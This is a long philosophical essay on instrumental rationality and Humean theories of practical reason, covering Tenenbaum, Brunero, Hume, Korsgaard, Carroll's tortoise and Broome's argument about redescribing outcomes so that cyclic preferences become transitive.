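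Tenenbaum's alternative, the extended theory of rationality, starts from actions that take time instead of from preferences at a moment. For example, someone might make batter in order to make a cake, and make the cake for a birthday. Brunero (2023), in *The extended theory of instrumental rationality and means-ends coherence*, sets out the theory's main principles. People who pursue an end should pursue means sufficient to achieve it. If they realise that they can't achieve all their ends together, they should give up at least one of the conflicting ends. On this theory, instrumental rationality has no other basic principles.

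On this theory, actions themselves can be rational or irrational, not only the choices behind them. Suppose Mary prefers apples to pears. If she climbs an electric fence to get an apple and predictably loses her sense of taste, she has chosen the fruit she prefers but acted irrationally in getting it. The theory also applies to how well people achieve their ends. In *Rational Powers in Interaction*, Tenenbaum (2023) imagines that he is about to buy a pretty good car when he finds an excellent one at the same price. He ought to buy the excellent car if doing so doesn't interfere with any of his other ends. We can therefore rank some options by how well they serve an end, even if we can't rank all the options by how well they serve all his ends together.

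### The self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn devised a harder test. Doctors fit a woman with a device that sends an electric current through her body. It has settings from 0 to 1,000, and she can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. She receives $10,000 each time she turns the device up by one setting, but she can never turn it down. At every setting, it seems worth going one step further. If she does this a thousand times, she will have $10 million and be in such agony that she would gladly give back all the money to return to 0.

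She prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but she prefers 0 to 1,000. Her preferences form a cycle, like the professor's, so she has no utility function. Someone who accepts the money pump argument will say that at least one of her preferences must be irrational, but it isn't obvious which. It would be odd if rationality required her to turn down $10,000 at setting 413 to avoid a difference she couldn't feel, but not at 412.

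According to Tenenbaum, she can rationally stop at a setting even if it is no better than its neighbours. She may have started with the ends of making as much money as possible and living without any pain. Once she learns about the device, she can't have both, so she has to revise at least one of them. She might decide to make a significant amount of money and suffer no more than a little pain. She can then stop at any setting that is an acceptable way of achieving both. If 200 is acceptable, 201 presumably is too, and she can rationally choose either. Had she revised her ends differently, she could have stopped much earlier or later.

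Moving from 200 to 201 is unlike getting a better car at no extra cost, because the better car doesn't affect any of the buyer's other ends. The woman also has the end of avoiding serious pain, and although no single step defeats it, enough of them together will. This gives her a reason to stop somewhere, but not a reason to stop at 200 in particular.

The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou has suggested that the woman could also sort the settings into categories, as people call meals awful, OK or superb, and avoid settings that fall into a bad one. Tenenbaum agrees that people can categorize each end separately, for example by calling an amount of money significant or a pain slight. He doubts that we can always classify combinations of money and pain this way, because it is unclear what would make one classification correct. He rejects the idea that the strength of the woman's desires could determine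 which one is correct.

If she goes all the way to 1,000, Tenenbaum thinks she has been irrational, even if she didn't act irrationally at any one moment. Gustafsson disagrees, arguing that if someone's beliefs and preferences are rational and none of their choices is irrational, nothing is left to make the sequence of choices irrational. People can act only at particular moments, so a requirement they can violate without violating it at any particular moment couldn't guide them. He can say that the self-torturer went wrong because her cyclic preferences were irrational all along.

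In reply to a similar objection from Erasmus Mayr, Tenenbaum describes someone skydiving for the first time. The guide opens the door and gives her some time to collect herself. She has to jump before the plane turns back, but no theory of rationality could determine the precise moment. Similarly, someone who wants to read *War and Peace* on a beach holiday has to read often enough to finish it, but at any given time it may be fine to go for a swim instead. If he expects to keep putting it off, he needs a stricter policy, such as reading ten pages before breakfast. In the same way, the self-torturer might decide in advance to stop at 200.

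This seems a good answer to the charge that the theory can't guide anyone. It doesn't show that the self-torturer's preferences are rational, and Gustafsson's money pump works just as well against them as against the professor's. But it weakens the case for requiring her to replace them with a complete and consistent ranking, because she can avoid disaster without one.

### Brunero's objections

Brunero argues that Tenenbaum's theory leaves out some clear cases of irrationality because it starts from actions. Suppose a swimmer decides to race tomorrow but is means-end incoherent about registering, just as Ada was about her exam. He has made a decision but hasn't yet acted on it, so there is no action to criticise.

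Tenenbaum allows actions to have gaps. Someone baking a cake is still baking it while they check on the cat or listen to the radio. The gap could also come at the start, before they have done anything else. Brunero answers that if the swimmer never does anything about the race, there is no action for the gap to be part of. He suggests that Tenenbaum should let intentions about the future give rise to requirements too.

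Tenenbaum replies that the swimmer has already begun if he has even turned down a party because of the race. If he really has done nothing, his problem may lie in his beliefs. Tenenbaum supports this with the case of a climber who intends to reach the top of Everest but doesn't believe he will. The climber believes he needs very expensive equipment, but he buys cheap equipment and hopes he is wrong. This seems coherent, but largely because he isn't sure he needs the expensive equipment. The swimmer has no such doubts about registration, so the example does little to resolve the problem he poses.

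Brunero's other objection concerns the principle that people should pursue sufficient means to their ends. Patty chairs a philosophy department and wants the dean to let her hire a logician. She knows that blackmailing the dean would work, but she refuses on principle. Instead she lobbies the dean's advisers and writes a detailed request, without knowing whether this will be enough. She knowingly pursues no means that she knows to be sufficient, yet she doesn't seem irrational.

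Requiring people to take whatever means are most likely to succeed wouldn't fix the principle, because Patty would then have to resort to blackmail, whatever her other ends. Requiring only means that might succeed would be too weak. As Tenenbaum points out, someone who wanted a house could then satisfy the principle by chatting to a rich stranger who might conceivably offer to buy them one. His solution is that people who don't know whether they can do something are only trying to do it, and that trying is a different action. A driver who learns that there may be roadblocks ahead can no longer say that she is driving to Rome, only that she is trying to. Patty's lobbying is likewise sufficient for trying to get a hire, though it may not be sufficient for getting one. Trying also comes with a ranking of means, since someone who is trying to do something will, other things being equal, prefer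 means that are more likely to work.

Brunero has several worries about the view that Patty's end is to try to get a hire. Patty would say she is after a hire, not an attempt at one, and if she gets it, we would naturally say she had been working towards it. Tenenbaum answers that an end is like a leader whose orders we carry out. If a leader ordered Patty to get a hire, she would have to explain that she can't be sure of getting one, and a reasonable leader would tell her to try her best. Even if she does get the hire, on Tenenbaum's view getting it isn't the end that guided her choice of means.

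A further worry is that people can consistently try to do two things that they can't consistently do. Suppose that Patty, as chair, automatically joins the hiring committee as soon as the dean approves a hire. She can't get a hire and stay off the committee, but it seems that she could try to do both. Tenenbaum accepts that it can be rational to try for two incompatible things. In an example of Michael Bratman's, someone playing a video game can't hit both of two targets but shoots at both anyway, because each is hard to hit and hitting either would win the game. But Patty's only way of staying off the committee is to prevent the hire, so she would be trying both to get a hire and not to get one, which is incoherent.

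Brunero then changes the story so that the head of mathematics has offered Patty one of his department's positions, and she only has to collect the paperwork from Mathematics Hall. She has an intense phobia of the building and refuses to go, so she keeps lobbying the dean's advisers instead. If refusing to blackmail someone turns Patty's end into merely trying to get a hire, refusing to enter Mathematics Hall should too. Brunero thinks Patty is instrumentally irrational in this case but not in the blackmail case, because she has a good reason for refusing only in the blackmail case.

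Tenenbaum's answer depends on what the phobia does to Patty. If she has lost control of her actions, he hesitates to call her either rational or irrational. If it makes her believe the building is dangerous, her belief is irrational, but she isn't instrumentally irrational. If going there would be so unpleasant that she has made staying away one of her ends, he thinks no theory of rationality should condemn her. The remaining possibility is that she thinks she ought to go and still doesn't, like the smoker who believes he ought to quit. Tenenbaum admits he isn't sure how to account for such cases. He can't adopt Brunero's explanation without giving up the Toleration Constraint, because that explanation would require him to judge whether what Patty cares about gives her a good reason to refuse.

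## Can taking the means to one's ends be the whole of practical rationality?

Tenenbaum thinks a theory of instrumental rationality should leave Patty to decide what to care about. But her ends might still be irrational by some other standard of practical rationality. Philosophers usually call someone a Humean if they think practical rationality requires only that people take the means to their ends, whatever those ends are. Hume's own argument seems to prove more than most Humeans want, because it also threatens the requirement to take the means.

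### Hume's argument

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume attacks the common idea that reason and passion compete to control what people do. He counts all desires and emotions as passions, including calm ones such as kindness to children.

Hume argues that reasoning can trace relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or discover causes and effects, but that neither can move anyone to act by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts with someone because he wants to know how much he must pay to settle his debt. Learning that one thing causes another makes no difference to people who care about neither. Hume infers that reason can't hold a passion back either, since only an opposing impulse could do that, and reason supplies no impulses. He concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". When a smoker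 resists a cigarette and seems to be following reason, Hume would say that a calm desire for health has overcome a violent craving. He thinks people mistake calm desires for reason because they hardly feel them.

His other argument is about representation:

1. Something can be contrary to reason only if it represents things as being a certain way, and so can be false.
2. Passions don't represent anything. An angry person's anger no more refers to something else than being thirsty or more than five feet tall does.
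3. So no passion is contrary to reason.

This is why Hume can say that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, or to prefer what one admits is the lesser good. He allows that people call passions unreasonable when someone fears or hopes for something that doesn't exist, or mistakenly chooses means that won't work. But strictly speaking, he thinks, only the false judgement is unreasonable. If Hume wants a fruit because he thinks it is delicious, and someone convinces him that it isn't, he will stop wanting it.

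### Did Hume believe in instrumental rationality?

Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, argues that these passages leave no room for any norm of practical reason. If reasoning can neither produce nor oppose a motive, it can't require anyone to intend a means. Suppose someone wants a persimmon, works out that there is one on top of the refrigerator, and has no competing desires. Most people would want to go and get it. On Millgram's reading of Hume, this is only a fact about human psychology, and someone who felt no such desire would be making no mistake. Nor would Ada be making a mistake when she fails to register. Millgram adds that this reading fits the image of reason as a slave better than the usual reading does, because if reason could require the passions to accept the means it had found, it would be giving orders to its masters.

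The philosophers Jean Hampton and Christine Korsgaard also read Hume as a sceptic about practical reason, but Kieran Setiya has objected to this reading. One ground for doubting it is that Hume uses "reason" narrowly, for the discovery of truth and falsehood, so he may only be denying that we can use this one faculty to criticise a passion. The word is also ambiguous. Broome notes in *Reason* that Hume, in his remark about the finger, uses it to mean rationality, which is a property of people. Whether someone has a reason not to prefer the destruction of the world is a different question. There might be plenty of reasons against the preference even if it is perfectly rational.

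Kong (2013), in *Hume and practical reason*, argues that if Hume thought nothing could guide action as a reason, he would lack the resources to justify his own account of political justice. But this may show only that Hume was inconsistent or that his views developed. Millgram suspects he changed his mind on some of these issues while finishing the *Treatise*.

Hume's premises are hard to accept without already agreeing with him. If all reasoning is either mathematical or about matters of fact, there is no practical reasoning, but someone who believes in practical reasoning will say that it is a third kind. Millgram explains the premises by Hume's theory of how thoughts get their content. Hume treated ideas as something like pictures, which represent things by resembling them and coming from them. He distinguished believing something from imagining it by how vivid the picture is, but vividness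 alone can't separate beliefs, imaginings and desires from one another. People who don't think of the mind this way have less reason to agree that passions represent nothing.

This may not be enough to free present-day Humeans from Hume's conclusion. *Hume and instrumental reason* argues that Hume's case against practical reason can be rebuilt from core assumptions of the modern view. So anyone who wants to keep only the demand to take the means to one's ends has to explain why that demand survives the rebuilt argument.

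### Two hotels

John Broome imagines a man who knows that his hotel is on fire and that he can escape only if he intends to go through the open window. The man intends to live, yet he sits on the windowsill, singing happily, until the flames reach him.

The man has no false beliefs about the fire, the window or what he needs to do, so Hume can find nothing unreasonable in him, though few cases of instrumental irrationality are clearer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that rage, grief, depression and distraction can also stop people from taking means they know to be necessary. Hume would have to say either that such cases always involve a false belief or that they are not irrational.

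Parfit (2001) describes the opposite situation. If he falsely believes that his hotel is on fire, it may be rational for him to jump into the canal, although he has no reason to. By Hume's test, the jump is at fault because it rests on a false judgement. But the jumper's intentions and beliefs are consistent, and if he had good evidence of a fire, even his false belief may be reasonable. So by this test we would criticise the person who responds sensibly to what he believes, but not the one who sings.

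A thorough sceptic can accept this and say that the singer is unfortunate or very odd, but not irrational. That position is consistent, but it doesn't defend the view that practical rationality consists in taking the means to one's ends. To defend that view, we have to add a requirement that Hume's argument doesn't supply. Accordingly, Hubin (1999), in *What's Special About Humeanism*, treats Humean theories of rationality as descendants of Hume's views, and doubts that Hume had a theory of practical rationality at all.

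### What could "only instrumental" mean?

Even with that requirement added, the claim that all practical rationality is instrumental is unclear. It might mean that means-end incoherence is the only kind of practical incoherence. This looks false, because people can be incoherent without neglecting a means to any of their ends. Examples are a smoker who believes he ought to quit but doesn't intend to, and a traveller who intends to be in New York and San Francisco on the same afternoon.

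Or it might be the claim that the only principle about reasons is that a reason for an end is also a reason for the means. If Ada has a reason to become a doctor, she has a reason to register. But this principle can't give her a reason to do anything unless she already has a reason for some end. The idea that she gets a reason to become a doctor just by making it her end is bootstrapping, which Broome rejects as incredible in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?* Without some further source of reasons, nobody would have a reason to do anything, which is the sceptic's view.

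A more promising claim is that people have reason to act only when the action would help bring about some state of affairs that they want or that is worth wanting. A desire-based theory of reasons implies this. Some value-based theories include it too, so people who accept it can still judge ends. On other value-based theories the claim is false, because people can have reason to honour or respect something, for example by standing for a minute's silence, even if this brings nothing about.

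The claim closest to the usual Humean view is that people can deliberate only about means. A desire-based theorist can say that when Ada wonders what she ultimately has reason to pursue, she is only trying to find out what she wants most. On a value-based theory, she also has to ask what is worth wanting. According to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Aurel Kolnai and Bernard Williams held nearly the reverse of the Humean claim, that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. On their view, working out how to reach an end is ordinary theoretical reasoning, such as learning from a timetable when trains leave for Edinburgh.

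Even if all deliberation is about means, people can still be wrong to pursue a particular end. A man who wants good health above all but intends to smoke is pursuing an end that his own desires count against, so a desire-based theory gives us grounds to criticise him. But it gives us no grounds to criticise his desires as a whole for being aimed at the wrong things.

The claims about desired outcomes and about deliberation are therefore both coherent. But someone who wants to use them to protect people's ends from criticism needs to show that reasons come from desires. It isn't enough to point out that the singer ought to have climbed through the window, because value theorists think so too.

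### Kant's two kinds of imperative

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant distinguishes hypothetical imperatives, which tell people to do something as a means to an end they have, from categorical imperatives, which do not depend on any such end. "If you intend to go to law school, take the entrance test" is hypothetical, so someone who gives up on law school can ignore it. "If someone is drowning nearby, help" is categorical, even though it also contains an "if", because it applies to people, and is supposed to give them a reason, whatever they are trying to achieve.

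Philippa Foot pointed out that a rule can apply to someone without giving him a reason to follow it. A guest who doesn't care about etiquette and has nothing to gain by following it still breaks its rules if he ignores them, but he may have no reason to follow them.

Kant thought that hypothetical imperatives needed no special explanation, because anyone who wills an end also wills the means to it, so far as reason has a decisive influence on their actions. Many Humeans gladly agree, because they can then treat the demand to take the means as obvious and ask Kant to justify the demand to help strangers.

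Hampton and others reply that the first demand needs explaining as much as the second. Ada has to register only because she intends to become a doctor, but the general requirement to take the means to one's ends seems to apply to everyone, whatever they want. Humeans who accept it have accepted one demand that doesn't come from anyone's desires, so they can't dismiss moral demands just because those don't either. They lose that objection to Kant, but it doesn't follow that there are any other demands of this kind.

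In *Against All Reason?*, Stephen Finlay defends desire-based views by doubting that rationality requires us to take the means to our ends. He argues that we would have to be able to reasonably expect people to follow such a requirement, and they would have to be able to break it, but no version meets both conditions. Kant's remark illustrates the difficulty. If willing the means is part of willing the end, we can expect it of everyone, but nobody can fail to do it, and it would follow that the man on the windowsill never intended to live. If people can will an end without willing the means, they can fail, but then we have to explain why they shouldn't.

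### Korsgaard on willing an end

Korsgaard (2008, first published 1997), in *The normativity of instrumental reason*, tries to explain how the requirement can bind people who are able to break it. On her view, wanting something is passive, whereas willing it means committing oneself to bring it about, which includes taking the means. Ada can't intend to become a doctor without making this commitment, but she can fail to honour it, and when Friday passes she has fallen short of a standard she set herself.

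Korsgaard thinks that people can make such a commitment only if they regard the end as good in some way and think there is a reason to pursue it. Otherwise we couldn't distinguish what they will from what they merely feel pulled towards. She concludes in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that unless there are also principles that direct people to adopt certain ends, nothing requires them to take the means to the ends they have. If she is right, Humeans can't accept the instrumental principle while denying that reason requires people to adopt any particular ends.

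People often pursue ends against their own judgement. Wallace gives the example of a teacher who, on the first warm day of the summer term, is tempted to skip class and go to the beach, and who may go without believing that the pleasures of the beach are a reason to miss the class. An angry or embittered person may even choose to do something because it seems bad. Such people can be good or bad at pursuing their ends, and Wallace mentions how much talent many of us show at procrastinating. If the teacher sets off for the coast and drives past the last petrol station knowing that the tank is empty, he is means-end incoherent in the usual way, and it doesn't seem to matter that he disapproves of the trip.

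Korsgaard has said that weak-willed people make an exception for the moment or for the case at hand. Wallace thinks this doesn't help. If making an exception means deciding that it is all right to give in today, the teacher is no longer acting against his judgement. If it means knowingly breaking a principle he still accepts, his choice to go to the beach does not express that principle.

Korsgaard also argues that a choice must involve a general principle, because it must be possible to fail to carry out a choice, and failure requires a standard. Wallace agrees that failure must be possible but says that a plan is enough of a standard. If the teacher decides to go to the beach and then never leaves the sofa, he has failed to do what he decided to do, whether or not he thought it worth doing.

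Korsgaard's remaining argument is that if timidity, idleness or depression always stopped someone from taking the means to their ends, that person would have no will, only one impulse after another. Critics, including Niko Kolodny, reply that this gives nobody a reason to take the means on a particular occasion. The singer in the hotel, for example, might have been perfectly reliable until that evening.

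Wallace's teacher is as awkward for Korsgaard as the singer is for Hume, because the requirement to take the means applies to him although he sees no reason to pursue his end. Humeans can take comfort from that, but they still have to explain why it applies.­

### Carroll's tortoise

Some philosophers have looked for the explanation in a puzzle about logic that Lewis Carroll published in 1895. Achilles shows a tortoise this argument:

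- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) So the two sides are equal to each other.

The tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise now accepts A, B and C, but still not Z. Achilles can keep adding premises forever without success, because the tortoise won't draw the conclusion from the premises he already has.

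The man on the windowsill is like the tortoise. He intends to live and knows what he must do, but doesn't intend to do it. Suppose we persuade him to adopt the further end of being instrumentally rational. Going through the window is now a means to two of his ends, but he doesn't take the means to his ends, so he goes on singing. Adding a third end wouldn't help either.

Peter Railton uses this to answer someone who asks why they should be practically rational. He thinks this person is asking whether being rational would serve their ends, and so already relies on instrumental rationality. They can't dismiss instrumental rationality as one more end they happen to have, because an end of that sort would never get them to act. But they could regard instrumental rationality as a capacity and ask why they should use it. People have many capacities they would do better not to use, such as the capacity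 to hold a grudge.

James Dreier draws a conclusion more favourable to Humeans. We can't give a reason to someone who never moves from ends to means, just as Achilles can't give the tortoise a reason to believe Z. Dreier infers that accepting instrumental rationality is a condition of being able to receive reasons at all, and that all reasons are ultimately instrumental.

The last step doesn't follow. A passer-by who couldn't work out how to reach a drowning child would be unable to act on a reason to save the child, but this doesn't show that the reason depends on what the passer-by wants. Similarly, the tortoise may have good reason to believe Z, because his evidence supports it, even if nobody can get him to draw the inference. The regress gives instrumental rationality a special place among the things practical reason may require, but it doesn't show that practical reason requires nothing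 else.

Korsgaard uses the same regress against philosophers who think it is simply a fact that we ought to take the means to our ends. Someone could accept this fact and still ask why they should apply it, and more facts wouldn't help. Defenders of this view can reply that anyone who accepts that they ought to do something, and then asks why they should, hasn't understood what they accepted.

### "The utility function is not up for grabs"

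Readers of the forum LessWrong sum up a recent version of the Humean view with the slogan "the utility function is not up for grabs". On this view, people should choose actions that suit their values, and should not change those values to avoid a difficulty in an argument. If someone shows Ada that her preferences commit her to an alarming gamble, she may look for a mistake in the reasoning or accept the gamble, but she shouldn't decide to care less about medicine just to escape the conclusion.

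On the slogan's discussion page at LessWrong (2009), one reader suggested in 2012 that the utility function *is* up for grabs, because people can have whatever utility function they like but have no choice about their later probabilities, which follow from their earlier ones. A Humean can accept both this claim and the slogan, though they sound opposed, because rationality doesn't require Ada to start with particular values or to replace the ones she has.

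The slogan allows for one exception, since people can be mistaken about what they want. Ada may sincerely believe that she wants to relieve suffering, then find that she has lost all interest in medicine when her brother drops out of his own course. Hume could agree that she made a mistake, but the mistake was in her belief about herself, not in her desire to outdo her brother.

This exception could cover many cases. If the gamble horrifies Ada, she can say that her horror reveals what she wanted all along, so she is correcting a description of her values rather than changing them. Sometimes this will be true. But the students who ranked two jobs differently depending on the question may have had no settled preference to be mistaken about. In such cases it is hard to tell whether someone is discovering a value or making one up.

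The slogan also assumes that people have a utility function, which the professor with the three contracts lacks. If the money pump shows that he is irrational, then rationality does require him to change his preferences, although each one may be rationally permissible on its own.

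## Can preferences be tested for consistency without being judged one by one?

People who think the professor must change his preferences, although each is permissible on its own, hold what John Broome calls a moderate Humean position. Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) defines a Humean as someone who believes that no preference can be irrational. An extreme Humean stops there, while a moderate Humean adds that some preferences are irrational in combination. For example, someone might have no preference between two actions apart from their results, and yet prefer the action whose result they like less. Or someone's preferences might be inconsistent, like the professor's, which violate transitivity.

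Broome argues that nobody can remain a moderate Humean. He thinks we can't find an inconsistency in what people choose without first deciding which individual preferences are rational, and a Humean has to say that they all are.

### Maurice stays at home

Broome's example is Maurice, who chooses between two activities at a time. As Buchak tells the story, he would rather stay at home than go sightseeing in Rome, because Rome bores him. He would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. But if the choice is between mountaineering and home, he goes mountaineering, because he doesn't want to be a coward. If we write X ≻ Y for "Maurice prefers X to Y", his preferences are

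H ≻ R, R ≻ M and M ≻ H.

This is a cycle, just like the professor's. But Maurice can reply that we have described his options badly. Staying at home when he could have gone to Rome is just a quiet week, whereas staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering is cowardly. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out what happens if we treat these as two outcomes. Let H(R) be staying at home when Rome was the alternative, and H(M) staying at home when mountaineering was. Then

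H(R) ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H(M).

These preferences no longer form a cycle, and utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 would represent them. Transitivity now requires Maurice to prefer H(R) to H(M), but none of his choices could conflict with that, because nobody can ever be offered a choice between the two. Broome calls a preference of this kind "non-practical".

Unfortunately, the professor can do the same thing. He preferred contract A to B, B to C and C to A. If we split A by the alternative the dean offered, we get A(B) ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A(C), which is transitive. He doesn't need a story about cowardice to do this. If we describe every option by what the person turns down to get it, each option can appear in only one choice, so choices can never form a cycle. We could give a utility of 1 to every option the person takes and 0 to every option they turn down.

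Transitivity then doesn't rule out anything a person could do. The money pump doesn't help, because it assumes that the professor ends up with the contract he started with, and he can now deny this. Decision theorists noticed this problem long before Broome. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin 2021) quotes Howard Raiffa, who complained in 1968 that with this much flexibility "no longer is zero the same as zero". Amos Tversky warned in 1975 that without constraints on how we interpret outcomes, the theory can't be used to predict what people do or to advise them.

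### A utility function for any behaviour

The same trick works for everything a person does. Take the week in which Ada intended to become a doctor and didn't register for the exam. We can define a utility function over complete courses of action by

u(h) = 1 if h is what Ada in fact does, and u(h) = 0 otherwise.

By this function, Ada spent the week as well as she could. We can do the same under uncertainty by assigning a utility of 1 to every course of events in which she responds to what happens as she actually would, and 0 to all others. Her way of behaving then has an expected utility of 1, whatever the probabilities, and no other way of behaving can have more.

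*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour if we apply it to histories of actions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that this includes the behaviour of an "agent" that does nothing.

We learn nothing new about Ada from such a function. *Higher-Order Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who orders the second most expensive wine. We could get the same order by giving that bottle the highest utility, but we would be wrong about its cause. If the restaurant added a more expensive bottle, someone who loved the original wine would still order it, whereas this person would switch. Buchak adds that if nobody can fail to maximise expected utility, we can't distinguish people who try to maximise it and make a mistake from people who are trying to do something else.

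### The last apple

The obvious solution is to forbid redescription, but this would condemn people who have done nothing wrong. The economist Amartya Sen gave an example in 1993, which Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, quote in full. A guest at a dinner table can take the last apple in the fruit basket (y) or take nothing (x). She would like the apple, but she behaves decently and takes nothing. If the basket had held a second apple (z), she would have taken y. In symbols, her choices are

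C({x, y}) = {x} and C({x, y, z}) = {y},

where C picks out what she chooses from the options in brackets. Most standard conditions for consistent choice forbid this. If y is good enough to choose when x and z are both available, it should still be good enough when z is gone and x is the only alternative.

A guest who declines the only apple in a basket, but would take that same apple if there were two, need not be irrational, because taking it leaves nothing for anyone else only when it is the last one. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

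In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. She learns from the offer of cocaine what kind of house it is. Suppose she gives tea at an ordinary house a utility of 1, staying at home 0.6, and tea at a house where people take cocaine 0. If she initially thinks there is a 5% chance that people take cocaine at the acquaintance's house, going to tea has an expected utility of 0.95, so she accepts. Once she hears about the cocaine, going to tea has an expected utility of 0, so she stays at home. Her preferences between fully described outcomes never change, and to see this we only have to distinguish the two kinds of tea.

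Bossert and Suzumura show how to allow for politeness without splitting outcomes. They list which options a norm forbids in each situation, and require only that a person's choice be at least as good as every option the norm permits. The norm forbids taking the apple, y, from {x, y}, so the guest can prefer the apple and still consistently leave it. This keeps what she wants separate from what she thinks she may do. But Bossert and Suzumura allow any list of prohibitions, so we could write one that forbids everything except what the person chose. We still need a way to tell a norm she follows from one we made up.

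### Broome's two remedies

We therefore have to allow some redescriptions but not all of them. Broome suggests two ways to do this:

- A principle of individuation: two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.
- A requirement of indifference: we may distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but people must be indifferent between two outcomes unless some difference makes it rational to prefer one.

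Suppose the fear of looking like a coward doesn't make it rational for Maurice to prefer H(R) to H(M). The first rule then treats both as the same outcome, H, so his preferences are cyclic again. The second rule treats them as different outcomes but requires him to be indifferent between them. That indifference violates transitivity, because H(R) ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H(M) implies H(R) ≻ H(M). Buchak notes that the two rules are equivalent for most purposes. If the fear does make the preference rational, Maurice's preferences are transitive under both rules. Broome leaves open whether it does.

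A Humean can accept neither rule. Under the second, it would be irrational to prefer H(R) to H(M), whatever else Maurice prefers, and Humeans refuse to make that kind of judgement. The first requires the same judgement to determine how many outcomes there are. But without some such rule, any pattern of practical preferences is permissible. In a passage that Mamou quotes, Broome concludes that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

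The argument depends on what "rational" means in these rules. Baccelli and Mongin point out that it could mean only that a preference fits the person's other attitudes. The polite guest would then count as rational because leaving the last apple fits her wish to be polite, and we wouldn't have to ask whether politeness is worth caring about. A Humean could accept a rule like that, but to apply it we would need to know what the guest cares about.

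### Does Maurice really care?

James Dreier's test is to ask Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering to staying at home because he cares about how the two are related. His preferences are rational if that is his reason, and irrational if he hadn't noticed the cycle or had noticed it and didn't care. As Buchak puts it, we should distinguish two outcomes if and only if the person actually has a preference between them.

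Dreier's objection to Broome's approach is that we can often think of a concern that would make someone's preferences consistent, but the person may not have it. A greedy guest might leave the last apple because she was confused about what was in the basket, and not out of politeness, which would have been a good reason.

To find out whether Maurice has the right concern, Dreier asks him to imagine choosing between H(R) and M. If he would rather have the quiet week than go mountaineering, although he prefers mountaineering to H(M), then he really does distinguish between the two ways of staying at home. Mamou gives two counterexamples to this test:

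- Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome because going to Italy when she could have stayed in her own country, its historical rival, makes her homesick. Nothing suggests that she prefers H(R) to M, so she seems to fail the test, yet her preferences are as reasonable as Maurice's.
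- Alanis is like Mauricette, except that she also happens to prefer H(R) to M, because she enjoys the relief of not being homesick in Rome even more than skiing. She passes the test, but Mamou thinks it misses what makes her choices reasonable, which is the relation between Rome and home.

Mauricette's case shows that it isn't enough to ask about home. For her, we should split Rome instead, which gives R(M) ≻ M ≻ H ≻ R(H). But her case still fits Dreier's general idea, since she cares about the difference between the two trips to Rome. Alanis is a weaker counterexample. To show that the test is too easy, Mamou would need someone who passes it but is still irrational, and Alanis doesn't seem irrational.

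Mamou expects Dreier to reply that we should test every such preference, and objects that this is too demanding. The number of preferences to test does grow quickly. Ten activities give 90 outcomes of the form "this one when that one was the alternative", and 4,005 pairs of those outcomes, of which only 45 are choices anyone could face. But Maurice has to account only for the cycles in his own preferences, and a question or two may be enough for those.

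Dreier's rule doesn't require judging what is worth caring about. But it allows any preferences to be rational if the person's concerns are unusual enough. If the professor minds having contract A when he could have had C, but not when he could have had B, his preferences satisfy the rule. Broome is therefore right that a moderate Humean can't condemn a pattern of practical preferences from the pattern alone. But this seems less damaging than Broome suggests, because the professor probably has no such concern, in which case his preferences are irrational.

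### Properties people want

The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks that people's preferences depend on the properties of outcomes. In Mamou's example, John wants to go to the cinema tonight, but this would disappoint his mother, who wants to spend the evening with him. Going to the cinema therefore has one property he wants and another he doesn't. On Pettit's approach, we should distinguish outcomes only if they differ in properties that the person wants or wants to avoid. Maurice may split home into two outcomes because only H(M) looks cowardly, and Mauricette may split Rome because only one of the trips would make her homesick.

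This rule explains why each of them makes the distinction, which Dreier's test doesn't. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that it is separate from Dreier's, since the properties people want are usually their reasons for the preferences he asks about. Like Dreier's test, the rule judges no desire irrational, but it relies on everyday psychology to determine which properties motivate people. If we may say the professor wants any property we can invent, transitivity again rules nothing out.

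Baccelli and Mongin point out that we would have to know both whether people distinguish the outcomes and whether they rank them as we suppose, which can be hard to find out. We could ask the dinner guest, but people who make Allais's choices may not understand the question. When asking isn't practical, Baccelli and Mongin would let us assume that people have whatever reason makes sense of their choices, as we do with the guest who hears about the cocaine. This assumption relies on some judgement about what is reasonable, but only as evidence of what people care about. A guest with an odder reason would still be rational if she really had it.

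People also have to apply their concerns consistently. Someone who makes Allais's choices might say that winning nothing is worse if they could have had a guaranteed $1 million, because they would regret taking the gamble. But if they take the guaranteed $1 million and then see that the gamble would have paid $5 million, they should regret that too. Baccelli and Mongin note that once we include both regrets, whether the choices fit expected utility theory depends on how strong each one is.

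### Leaving the description out of the theory

Mamou defends moderate Humeans differently, arguing that Broome expects decision theory to do something outside its scope. Before we can apply the theory, someone has to describe the problem, including everything the person cares about. If H, R and M capture everything Maurice cares about, he is irrational. If he also cares whether he looks like a coward, we need the longer list, and he is rational. He can't claim that both descriptions are complete, but decision theory doesn't determine which one is. Moderate Humeanism, as Mamou understands it, applies only once we have a description, so it neither permits nor forbids redescription.

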